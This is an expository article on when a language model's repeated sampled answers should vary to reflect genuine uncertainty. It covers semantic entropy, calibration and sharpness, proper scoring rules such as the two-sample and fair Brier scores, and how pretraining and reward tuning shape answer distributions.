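# When a language model's sampling variability should reflect real uncertainty

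## What it means to read repeated samples as a forecast

A language model writes text by drawing one small piece at a time from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of France 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and gets Paris 35 times, Lyon ten times and Nice five times. Current models do better than this on France, but the example stands in for harder questions. Dividing by 50 gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which researchers can score as a forecast, like a meteorologist's 70% chance of rain. They disagree about when a model's answers should vary like this and when they should be the same every time.

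### From next-token probabilities to an answer distribution

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate this with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. The software may pick "David", and after the model computes new probabilities with "David" added to the text, the software may pick "Fincher". The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

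Users can change the sampling probabilities without changing what the model has learned. One way is to adjust the temperature, T. The software divides the model's raw token scores by T before turning them into probabilities. For one-token answers, that amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 the opening forecast is unchanged. At T = 0.5 it sharpens to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at T = 2 it flattens to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Another common setting, top-p sampling, discards the least likely tokens. With p at 0.8, it removes Nice from the opening forecast and raises Paris to 0.78. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. When asked who voiced Gomez in the *Addams Family* cartoons, the model always gives the right answer, "John Astin", if the software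 takes the most likely token at each step. If the software samples instead, the model sometimes answers "Ted Cassidy".

Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary way to sample is at the temperature used in training, typically 1, with no tokens discarded. The share of samples giving each answer then converges on the model's probability for that answer, though slowly. With 50 samples, an answer with a probability of 0.7 will have a share between 0.64 and 0.76 only about 70% of the time.

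Replies also vary in wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three strings but one answer, so replies have to be grouped by meaning before they are counted. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used a second language model to judge whether two replies imply each other in the context of the question, and grouped those that did. An answer's probability is then the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it, a method described earlier in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). When a company does not disclose token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can be used instead, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this worked about as well. The result is the answer distribution, which is the probability that a model gives each distinct answer to one prompt after grouping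 by meaning.

Grouping answers by meaning matters because rewording a prompt can shift probability between phrases that mean the same thing. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a clinical model that gives "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one prompt, then 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded one. The most likely phrase changes, but the two phrases total 0.60 both times. Grouping can also fail, as in one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, where the software counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such errors split one answer into several groups and inflate the apparent uncertainty, particularly for short trivia answers.

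Entropy condenses the spread into one number, H = −Σ p ln p, where p runs over the answers' probabilities. It is zero when one answer has everything and, with three answers, reaches its maximum of about 1.10 when they tie. The opening example gives

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80.

If the 35 Paris replies came in three wordings, used 20, 10 and 5 times, and were not grouped by meaning, the entropy would be 1.47, and the extra 0.67 would come from phrasing alone. Entropy computed after grouping is called semantic entropy. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy was lower for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over raw strings. Chance would give 50%.

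Instead of sampling, a user can ask the model to write down a probability for each city. These numbers, called the stated distribution, may differ from each city's share of the samples. Dixon treats the two as separate measurements because a printed "70%" may reflect rounding or a habit of following instructions.

Keeling and Street describe how researchers usually infer a model's confidence from repeated samples. If 95 of 100 replies name Fincher, researchers credit the model with about 95% confidence in that answer, and if only 40 do, with about 40%. Keeling and Street find no positive argument for why repeated answers should track belief, even at the right temperature. Reading the share of replies that give each answer as a forecast doesn't require such an argument, because anyone can score a forecast against the facts without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

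### Calibration and sharpness

The standard check on a probability forecaster comes from meteorology. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considers all the days on which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of those days and the same agreement holds at every other probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) apply the same test to language models. They draw 50 samples per question at temperature 1, group them, and treat the share of the most frequent answer as the model's confidence. If the model is well calibrated, the most frequent answer should be right for 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

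A single question cannot show whether a model is calibrated. The opening forecast put most of its weight on Paris, the correct answer, but that does not establish calibration. A miss would not have ruled it out either, because a calibrated forecaster's 70% favourites fail three times in ten. A single case can refute only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1. Calibration is a property of a forecaster on a particular set of questions, so a model may be calibrated on trivia but not on arithmetic. *The calibration question* (1984), a paper in the philosophy of science, goes further and treats calibration as a characteristic of an assessor's entire body of opinion.

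A forecaster can also be calibrated while knowing very little. Dawid mentions one who quotes the long-term frequency of rain every day. He is calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. They lack sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is, whether or not it is right. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) point out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. Sharpness is therefore visible on a single question. Gneiting and his coauthors recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Proper scoring rules, under which honest probabilities earn the best expected score, reward both qualities.

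Their simulation shows how a forecaster can justify a narrow forecast. In each of 10,000 rounds, it drew a number μ from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1, then drew the outcome from another bell curve centred on μ, also with variance 1. One forecaster saw μ and forecast the second curve. Another did not see μ and always forecast a curve centred on zero with variance 2. Both passed the usual calibration check. Seeing μ justified the informed forecaster's variance, which was half the other's. But she could not justify a variance below 1, because nobody could foresee how far the outcome would fall from μ.

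### Four things that spread can express

A split of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 among sampled answers is a defect when the question is about France. For other questions, the same split may be the best available forecast, or it may not reflect doubt at all.

In the French case, the spread comes from ignorance. The same is true in an example from Farquhar and colleagues, where a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could remove it. A model should show it when it does not know the answer and has no reason to otherwise.

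Uncertainty that comes from chance in the world, by contrast, is aleatoric, meaning that a better-informed model would still have it. If a model is told that a bag holds seven red balls, two blue and one green, and is asked which colour someone will draw, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are exactly right, and more information about bags would not improve them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same point with a fair coin, for which no extra context or training data could beat 50%.

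Samples can also vary because the question is ambiguous. "Who won the final?" has many answers unless the sport and year are specified. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) created such questions by taking ones with a single answer and deleting the context that determined it. A model trained on every sports result would still have no basis for deciding which final the user meant, so this uncertainty also counts as aleatoric. Goloburda and colleagues note that the label fits loosely, because the user can remove the ambiguity by clarifying the question.

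Last, samples can vary simply because there are several good ways to answer. Grouping them by meaning removes differences in wording, but not differences among correct answers. Goloburda and colleagues use the request "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert." A model could name camels 70% of the time, foxes 20% and scorpions 10%, and be right every time. They cite earlier work in which the top answer's probability fell as the number of valid answers grew, while the valid answers' combined probability held steady. The entropy of such a distribution is a poor guide to whether the model will make a mistake.

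One question can mix several of these. Taparia and colleagues point out that "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?" could mean his first credited role or his earliest appearance on screen, and a model may lack the facts to answer either version.

### Training, and two models with the same samples

How much a model's answers vary depends on its training as well as on the question. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and receives a larger penalty the less probability it gave the actual next token. A model that has had only this stage is a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. Preference optimization shifts probability towards responses that people preferred. Reinforcement learning has the model generate responses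 and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The reward may come from a correct result in mathematics or from a second model that predicts human ratings, so the last two stages overlap. A base model that has gone through any of the later stages is a tuned model.

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that how often a tuned model gives an answer across repeated samples should not be read as its confidence in that answer. Pretraining aims to match a distribution, but an instruction to answer a question calls for the single best response. If a coin favours heads, even slightly, a model asked to predict the toss is most accurate when it says heads every time. They consider it a category error to call this overconfidence, and say that a user who wants probabilities should ask the model to state a distribution.

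The point about accuracy is right, so a narrow answer distribution is not by itself a malfunction. The shares are still informative, since the spread of answers from the tuned models in Farquhar and colleagues' main tests separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. But that is evidence only about ranking. It doesn't show whether an answer with a 90% share is right 90% of the time, which anyone treating the share as a probability needs to know.

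The difficulty is greatest when the samples don't vary at all. Suppose two models both answer Paris 50 times out of 50. The first has learned the fact thoroughly. The second is the model that used to split its answers 35, 10 and 5. Further tuning rewarded it for committing to one answer, as tuning often does, without teaching it anything more about France. Both distributions have an entropy of zero, and drawing another thousand samples would not distinguish the models.

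Here the second model happens to be right, but Taparia and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B consistently answered "The Gangster" to a question about Walter Matthau, where the reference answer is "The Kentuckian". Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not address consistent errors of this kind. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that low token probabilities might in principle catch some of them. If every sample at temperature 1 has the same meaning, though, most of the remaining token-level uncertainty is probably about phrasing.

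Unanimity carries some information about whether an answer is right. Taparia and colleagues sorted trivia questions by how much the answers changed under resampling and under rewording of the question. When both kinds of variation were high, 83% of answers were wrong, compared with 17% when both were low, according to a rough marking method based on word overlap. The wrong answers in the low-variation group looked as settled as the correct ones. Over 1,000 questions that each of the two models answers unanimously, the first might be right 990 times and the second 700. Checking the answers against a key would show which model's certainty was justified, but this can't be determined from the 50 replies about France.

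## What scoring rules say about when samples should vary

Grading a model's answers against a key requires a rule for assigning points. Some rules give the highest average score to a model that varies its answers to match its uncertainty, while others, including the most common one, give it to a model that always gives the same answer.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast based on the outcome. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a forecaster thinks A has a probability of 0.7. If more confident reports scored higher on average, she would have a reason to exaggerate. *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007) calls a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the distribution the outcome comes from, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Let S(P,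 Q) be the average score for reporting P when outcomes come from Q. A proper rule has S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P, and a strictly proper one has equality only when P = Q.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects to earn

p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

The slope of this expression in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p, zero at r = p and negative when r is above p. The expected score is therefore highest when the report is honest. With p = 0.7, the average score is −0.61 for reporting 0.7 and −0.76 for reporting 0.9. For reporting 1, it is minus infinity, because B will sometimes be right.

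The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. With two answers it is the squared difference between the reported probability of A and the outcome, counted as 1 if A is right and 0 if B is. The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can change p(1 − p) only by learning more, and the other term is zero only when r = p. At p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.9 and 0.30 for a report of 1. Exaggerating adds much less to the penalty than it does under the logarithmic score, but it always adds something. This is true whether p is 0.7 because the forecaster is unsure of a fact or because she is drawing from a bag in which she knows 70% of the balls are red.

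Gneiting and Raftery prove a general result that explains both cases. For any fixed report, the expected score plotted against the true probability is a straight line, because it is an average of two fixed scores weighted by that probability. If penalties are counted as negative scores, an honest forecaster's expected score under a proper rule follows the top edge of the lines for all possible reports. The rule is strictly proper if that edge curves everywhere. On a straight stretch, the same report would be best for a whole range of beliefs, so readers could not tell from it which of those beliefs the forecaster held.

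### One sampled answer

Many tests of language models never ask for a distribution. They draw one answer per question and award a point if it matches the key. Let q be the probability that the model's sample is A, and suppose again that A is right with probability 0.7. The expected score is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This is a straight line in q, so the best choice is at one end. If p is 0.7, always answering A scores 0.70 on average, while answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. For a general p, the slope is 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.5. A model should therefore answer A every time whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. Its samples have zero entropy in both cases, so they show only which answer is likelier.

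A linear score, as Gneiting and Raftery call it, equals the probability given to the outcome that occurred. They show that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) rejects it as a measure of language models for the same reason, since a model can maximize it by putting all its probability on the most frequent outcome.

No rule for scoring a single answer can make varied answers score better on average than the best fixed answer. Each possible answer has an expected score, and a model that mixes its answers gets a weighted average of those scores, which can't exceed the largest. Ferro (2014) reached this conclusion about weather forecasts in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, where an ensemble is a set of simulated outcomes. With a single simulation, the only rules that never penalize honest sampling are trivial ones, which don't distinguish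 it from other reasonable ways of sampling. For example, if an event has a probability of one quarter, a simulation that draws "yes" a quarter of the time has an average Brier penalty of 3/8, while one that always says "no" has an average penalty of 1/4.

Majority voting creates a different incentive, because the examiner draws many samples and marks only the most frequent answer. A model that answers A 51% of the time then earns 0.70, the same as one that always answers A. Gneiting and Raftery call this the zero-one score, which is proper but not strictly proper. It doesn't reward a model for concentrating its samples on one answer or for matching their frequencies to its uncertainty.

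The "belief" in these sums can be a frequency across problems rather than a mental state. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) describes a class of problems that a model cannot tell apart. In 70% of them the usual method works and the answer is A, while the other 30% contain a subtle condition that makes the answer B. Unless the model learns to spot the condition, it can do no better than treat them all alike. If it always answers A, it gets the best single-sample score, but resampling will never produce B on the problems where B is right. If it instead answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, someone who can check several answers can still find B, and a majority vote still picks A.

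### Two sampled answers

A second sample makes proper scoring possible. Give the model one point for each sample that matches the outcome, and subtract one point if the samples match each other. The expected total in the example is

2(0.3 + 0.4q) − [q² + (1 − q)²] = −0.4 + 2.8q − 2q²,

which peaks at q = 0.7. Always answering A now earns 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40. Honest sampling earns 2 × 0.58 − 0.58 = 0.58, because the probability that two honest samples agree is also 0.7² + 0.3².

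When there are only two possible answers, a pair of samples scores 1 if at least one is right and −1 if both are wrong. A model that always answers A gets both samples wrong whenever B is right, which is 30% of the time. An honest sampler, which answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, gets both wrong only 21% of the time, so its average score is higher.

The rule works for any number of possible answers. If b(a) is the probability that answer a is right and q(a) is the probability that the model gives it, the expected score is

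Σ b(a)² − Σ [q(a) − b(a)]²,

so any departure from b costs points. This is the Brier score in another form. Subtracting the two-sample score from 1 gives, on average, the squared difference between forecast and outcome summed over all the answers.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* uses a scoring rule that requires only samples, because its model generates text in chunks by a method that doesn't reveal probabilities. To check the rule, the paper scored ordinary language models throughout their training with both the usual logarithmic loss and a measure built from two-sample scores on runs of one to four tokens. The correlation was −0.966, which is negative because the loss falls as a model improves while the sample-based measure rises. This supports using samples in place of probabilities to score text prediction, but the test didn't cover question answering.

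Fan uses the same algebra to find what single-sample marking adds to a proper score. The probability that one sample is right equals half the two-sample score plus half the probability that two samples agree. For the model that always answers A, that is 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70, and for the honest sampler it is 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58. The agreement term doesn't depend on the answer key, so a model gains from it by concentrating on one answer even if that answer is wrong. Fan also proves that only a deduction of exactly one point makes honesty best for every set of beliefs. In the example, the best q would be 0.9 if a matching pair lost half a point, and 0.6 if it lost two points.

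The rule assumes that each question has one right answer. If a model is asked to name an animal that lives in the desert, answering "camel" twice earns 1, while answering "camel" and "fox" earns 2. The extra point rewards variety that has nothing to do with uncertainty. Grouping errors can also distort the score. If the software treats "Lyon" and "the city of Lyon" as different wrong answers, the pair scores 0 when it should score −1.

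### Partial credit for near misses

For a question about a date, it seems harsh to treat an error of one year like an error of a century. Gneiting and Raftery describe a family of proper rules, often called kernel scores, that can take distance into account. Choose a measure g of how far apart two answers are. The score is then

½ E g(X, X′) − E g(X, y),

where X and X′ are independent samples, y is the outcome and E denotes an average. Samples far from the outcome lower the score, and samples far from each other raise it. If g is 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones, the formula gives half the two-sample score, minus a constant. With ordinary distance between numbers it gives the continuous ranked probability score that weather forecasters use, and with distance between points in several dimensions, raised to a power below 2, it gives the energy score.

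Suppose a model gives two dates for an event that happened in 1998. If the dates are 1990 and 1995, it scores −3, because the nearer guess is three years off. If they are 1990 and 1999, it scores 0, the same as for giving 1998 twice, because the guesses fall on either side of the true date. A model that always guessed widely would still score badly whenever both guesses fell far from the true date on the same side, so the rule is less generous than it looks.

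The guarantee requires the similarity measure g to be negative definite, which roughly means that it behaves like a squared distance between points in space. Sorting answers into non-overlapping groups meets this condition, but a language model's rating of how similar two sentences are may not.

The logarithmic score has no such version. Fan notes that no finite number of samples can estimate it without bias. In practice, an answer with a probability of 1% fails to appear in 50 samples about 60% of the time. If the missing answer turns out to be right, a forecast made from the raw sample shares gives it zero probability and scores minus infinity.

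### Correcting for a finite number of samples

Evaluators often draw ten or more samples and apply the Brier score to the share that gives each answer. This introduces a small bias towards overconfidence. With m samples, the share varies randomly around the model's actual probability q for that answer, and this variation adds q(1 − q)/m to the expected penalty. A model can reduce this extra penalty by varying its answers less.

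Ferro calculated the bias for an event with a true probability of 0.25. With two samples per forecast, the plain Brier score is best when the model never predicts the event. With four samples the best-scoring probability is 0.17, and with eight it is 0.21. More samples reduce the bias, but it can still be a problem for rare events. *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, a talk hosted by the European weather centre ECMWF, gives an example with 50 samples and an event that happens 1% of the time, in which forecasts that never include the event get the best average score.

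Ferro's "fair" Brier score removes the bias. If i of m samples say yes, and y is 1 when yes is right and 0 otherwise, the penalty is

(i/m − y)² − i(m − i)/[m²(m − 1)].

Suppose seven of ten samples say yes. The correction is 7 × 3/(100 × 9), or about 0.023. It lowers the plain penalty from 0.09 to 0.067 if yes is right, and from 0.49 to 0.467 if no is right.

The fair score is the share of sample pairs in which both answers are wrong. Ten samples form 45 pairs. When yes is right, both answers are wrong in three pairs, and 3/45 is 0.067. When no is right, both are wrong in 21 pairs, and 21/45 is 0.467. The score is thus the two-sample rule averaged over every pair, with the points turned into a penalty between 0 and 1. Nine right answers in ten get the same zero penalty as ten in ten, because no pair contains two wrong answers. Ferro shows that any fair rule for yes-or-no outcomes must have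 this property. The score is therefore coarse on a single question and needs averaging over many.

Leaving out the correction doesn't always change a ranking. In Ferro's comparison of two seasonal rainfall forecasts, the fair scores were typically about 5% lower and usually put the forecasts in the same order. Omitting it is riskier when comparing a unanimous model with a varied one, because the correction is zero for the unanimous model and positive for the varied one. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a nearly identical correction where it can't affect rankings. Researchers there compare several confidence measures with the same sample-based estimate of how often a model gets a question right, so the correction shifts each measure's score by the same amount.

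The fair score evaluates the distribution behind the samples. Someone who must act on ten particular answers may care more about those ten, and *Ensemble forecasts*, the documentation for the forecasting package scoringrules, explains that the package scores the samples as issued by default for that reason. The fair score's correction also assumes independent samples. Samples from fresh conversations are independent, but ten guesses listed in one reply generally aren't, because each guess can depend on the ones before it. Ferro shows that no useful rule is fair for every kind of dependence.

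### When a narrow distribution is earned

If honest reporting is best, a forecaster can improve her expected score only by learning something that moves her probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Gneiting and colleagues turned this idea into the advice to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. For a language model, this means low-entropy sampling is justified if answers are right as often as their shares of the samples imply. Among models that meet this condition, the one with the most concentrated answers is best.

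Suppose three models each answer 1,000 questions with two candidate answers, and each would get 700 right if it had to commit to one answer per question. Cautious splits its samples 70 to 30 on every question. Informed can distinguish the questions it is more likely to get right, so it splits its samples 90 to 10 on those 500 questions and evenly on the other 500. Both are calibrated. Committed always gives the answer it rates as more likely.

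| Model | Average entropy | Points per question, one sample | Points per question, two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Informed | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Committed | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Informed and Committed both have lower entropy than Cautious. Informed's entropy is lower because it has more knowledge, and its two-sample score is higher than Cautious's. Committed has stopped varying its answers without gaining knowledge, so its two-sample score is lower, although it scores higher than Cautious when an examiner marks one sample per question.

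The test is only as good as the calibration check. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster picks 30% of days at random. She predicts rain with certainty on those days and sunshine with certainty on the rest. Her average forecast matches the climate and her forecasts are as sharp as possible, but they carry no information about which days will be rainy. Grouping the days by forecast would reveal this, because it would rain on only 30% of the days when she predicted rain.

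Forecasters with built-in errors can pass stricter checks too. In their simulation, Gneiting and colleagues compared an informed forecaster, one who always quoted the long-run distribution, and two with built-in errors. One of these two blended the right distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random, and the other chose at random among three faulty forecasts. All four forecasters passed the usual calibration check. The informed forecaster's 90% intervals were the narrowest, at 3.29 on average, against 3.62 and 3.68 for the two with errors and 4.65 for the long-run forecaster. Proper scores ranked the four in the same order, from best to worst.

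The idea that sharpness always identifies the ideal forecaster is a conjecture, though, and the paper constructs cases in which a forecaster passes one kind of calibration check while being sharper than the ideal. When sharpness and a proper score disagree, the score is the safer guide, because no forecaster can expect to score better than the true distribution. Its weakness is that it combines calibration and sharpness in one number, but researchers can separate them by splitting the Brier score into parts.

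### Answering, forecasting and drawing on request

Whether a model should vary its answers depends on what its samples are for. Suppose Wagner and Abend's biased coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model asked for its best guess is answering, and should say heads every time. If someone intends to collect many replies and treat the share of each answer as its probability, the model is forecasting, and should say heads in 70% of them.

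A user can also ask the model to simulate a toss, which means drawing from a requested distribution. If the user asks for a fair coin, heads should come up half the time, whatever the model would predict about a real coin. The model may be certain about what the user wants and still need to vary its output. A model that answers every request for a roll of a fair die with "four" has a total variation distance of 5/6 from the right distribution, although each reply looks fine on its own.

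Users who want a simulation usually ask for one. Answering and forecasting are harder to tell apart, because the prompt can be identical and only the later use of the samples differs. This supports Wagner and Abend's objection to calling low entropy overconfidence in a model built to give the best answer. Their objection is also supported by the fact that a single sample is most likely to be right if the model always gives the likeliest answer. The model can report its confidence separately if the user wants it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a reward under which the best policy is to give the likeliest answer along with an honest probability that it is right.

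That reply works only if the separate number exists and people use it. A reward for correctness alone doesn't produce that number. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classifies such a reward as only weakly proper, because a model earns no more for reporting its honest confidence than for reporting any other.

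Some users read agreement as confidence. In interviews for *RELIC* (2023), a tool for comparing a model's samples, one participant planned to trust the model if the first three samples agreed, but recognized that three might not be enough. Participants in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) also checked replies against one another when they saw several at once. The evidence is limited. That experiment found no statistically significant effect of showing several replies on how people rated the system, and some participants took disagreement as a sign of broad knowledge. Researchers have also encouraged users to read agreement as confidence. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) says consistency can be used to tell users how far to trust an answer, even though it argues that consistency is a separate property from accuracy.

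Suppose a user of the three invented models trusts an answer whenever three samples agree. Informed gives three matching answers on 49% of questions, and those answers are right 80% of the time. Committed gives three matching answers on every question and is right 70% of the time, so the user's rule filters out nothing. Even variation that reflects real uncertainty helps this user only if the model varies more on some questions than on others. Cautious gives three matching answers on 37% of questions, purely by chance, and is right on 67% of those.

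Wagner and Abend are therefore right that Committed makes no mistake as an answerer. But anyone who treats its unanimous replies as near-certainty is using it as a forecaster, and its forecast is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

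## How pretraining and later tuning shape the spread of answers

Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, which favours probabilities that match actual frequencies. Reinforcement learning usually rewards single sampled answers, which favours always giving the most likely answer. In theory, base models should therefore be roughly calibrated, and later tuning can make them overconfident, but both predictions depend on conditions that may not hold.

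### Why log loss should give calibrated answers

In pretraining, the penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The penalties for a passage add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole passage. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the average penalty, called the log loss, into two terms. One is the entropy of the training text, which the model cannot change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

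KL(d‖p) = Σ d(x) ln [d(x)/p(x)],

where d(x) is the frequency of passage x in the text and p(x) is its probability under the model. This term is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a perfect learner would give each answer as often as the text does.

No real model reaches that minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues base their argument on a weaker assumption, that no easy change to the model would reduce its loss. As in their calibration test, they group replies with the same meaning into classes and define the model's confidence as the probability of its most likely class.

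Suppose that on questions where a model is 70% confident, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every reply in the top class by 0.64 and rescaling would bring the confidence down to 60% without changing the relative probabilities of different wordings. The average loss would change by

0.6 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ −0.023.

More generally, if the multiplier is e^τ, then τ = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and the slope of the loss in τ at that point is confidence minus accuracy. A small change in τ in the right direction lowers the loss unless the two are equal, in which case no change helps because the loss curves upwards. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind, at any level of confidence, would reduce its loss. They also prove that nearly calibrated models are the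 ones whose loss such adjustments could barely reduce.

Nakkiran and colleagues next assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. This is plausible because developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers, by contrast, often keep training for accuracy while the held-out loss gets worse, and some of those classifiers are severely overconfident. A theorem by Błasiok and colleagues partly supports the assumption. It shows roughly that if small networks can represent a set of changes, those changes cannot improve the lowest-loss network in a slightly larger family, but it does not show that ordinary training finds that network. The assumption also has to hold on each set of test questions separately, since overconfidence on one set and underconfidence on another could cancel out on average.

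The last step is to make the adjustment token by token, the only way a language model can adjust a reply. Suppose a model would name Paris 70% of the time and should apply the multiplier of 0.64 to that answer. It has to multiply the probability of "Paris" as a first token by 0.64 and leave "Lyon" unchanged. If "The" could begin a reply naming either city, with a 70% chance of Paris, its multiplier is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.75. The model then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The whole adjustment requires the chance that the reply will name Paris, both at the start and after each token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with access to those chances could make the adjustment with a small extra circuit, but they do not prove that training would produce the circuit.

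These steps support the conjecture that a base model will be calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before writing its first token. This prediction doesn't require identifying the right answer, so researchers can check the condition without an answer key, by training a small set of extra weights to predict the model's answer distribution from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments mostly supported the conjecture. The condition is likely to fail when a model reasons step by step, because the model often cannot predict its conclusion before working through the problem.

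The theory predicts that a model's answers will match those found in text, even when the text is wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues, for example, would not expect a model to be calibrated on a test built from common misconceptions. The argument also applies to supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss, but the model is then trained to match the fine-tuning data. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that the best fine-tuned model reproduces the frequencies in those data. The argument does not cover reinforcement learning, which has a different objective.

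### The effect of a reward

Developers who use reinforcement learning often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. For one question, the quantity to maximize is

Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/p₀(a)],

where p₀(a) is the base model's probability for answer a, p(a) is the new probability, r(a) is the average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one.

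At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires r(a) − β ln [p(a)/p₀(a)] to be the same for every answer, so

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the quantity being maximized equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of p from this optimum. Training with the penalty is therefore the same as matching a fixed target distribution. With two answers, the odds on the first are multiplied by exp[(r₁ − r₂)/β].

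Suppose a model cannot tell apart a set of questions, and answer A is right on 60% of them and B on the other 40%. A calibrated base model gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If a right answer earns one point, the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With β = 0.05, tuning multiplies the odds on A by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, which raises A's probability to 98.8%. The model has learned nothing new about which questions have which answer, and A is still right only 60% of the time.

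| Penalty strength β | Probability of A | Entropy | Points per question, one sample | Points per question, two samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 98.8% | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

As the KL penalty weakens, the model scores higher when an examiner marks one sample but lower under the two-sample rule, which rewards an honest spread. The penalty does little here because always answering A, and never B, gives a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. At β = 0.05, the penalty subtracts 0.026 points, while the average reward rises by 0.08.

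### When the reward counts as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales. Here the base model provides the prior, and exp(r/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also describes the tuned model as the base model updated to account for the reward.

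This gives a test of whether lower entropy is justified. Suppose training exposes the model to an observation that is nine times as probable if A is right as if B is right. Bayes' rule raises the probability of A from 60% to 93%. With β = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.11 has the same effect, and the new confidence is justified because A will be right in 93% of such cases.

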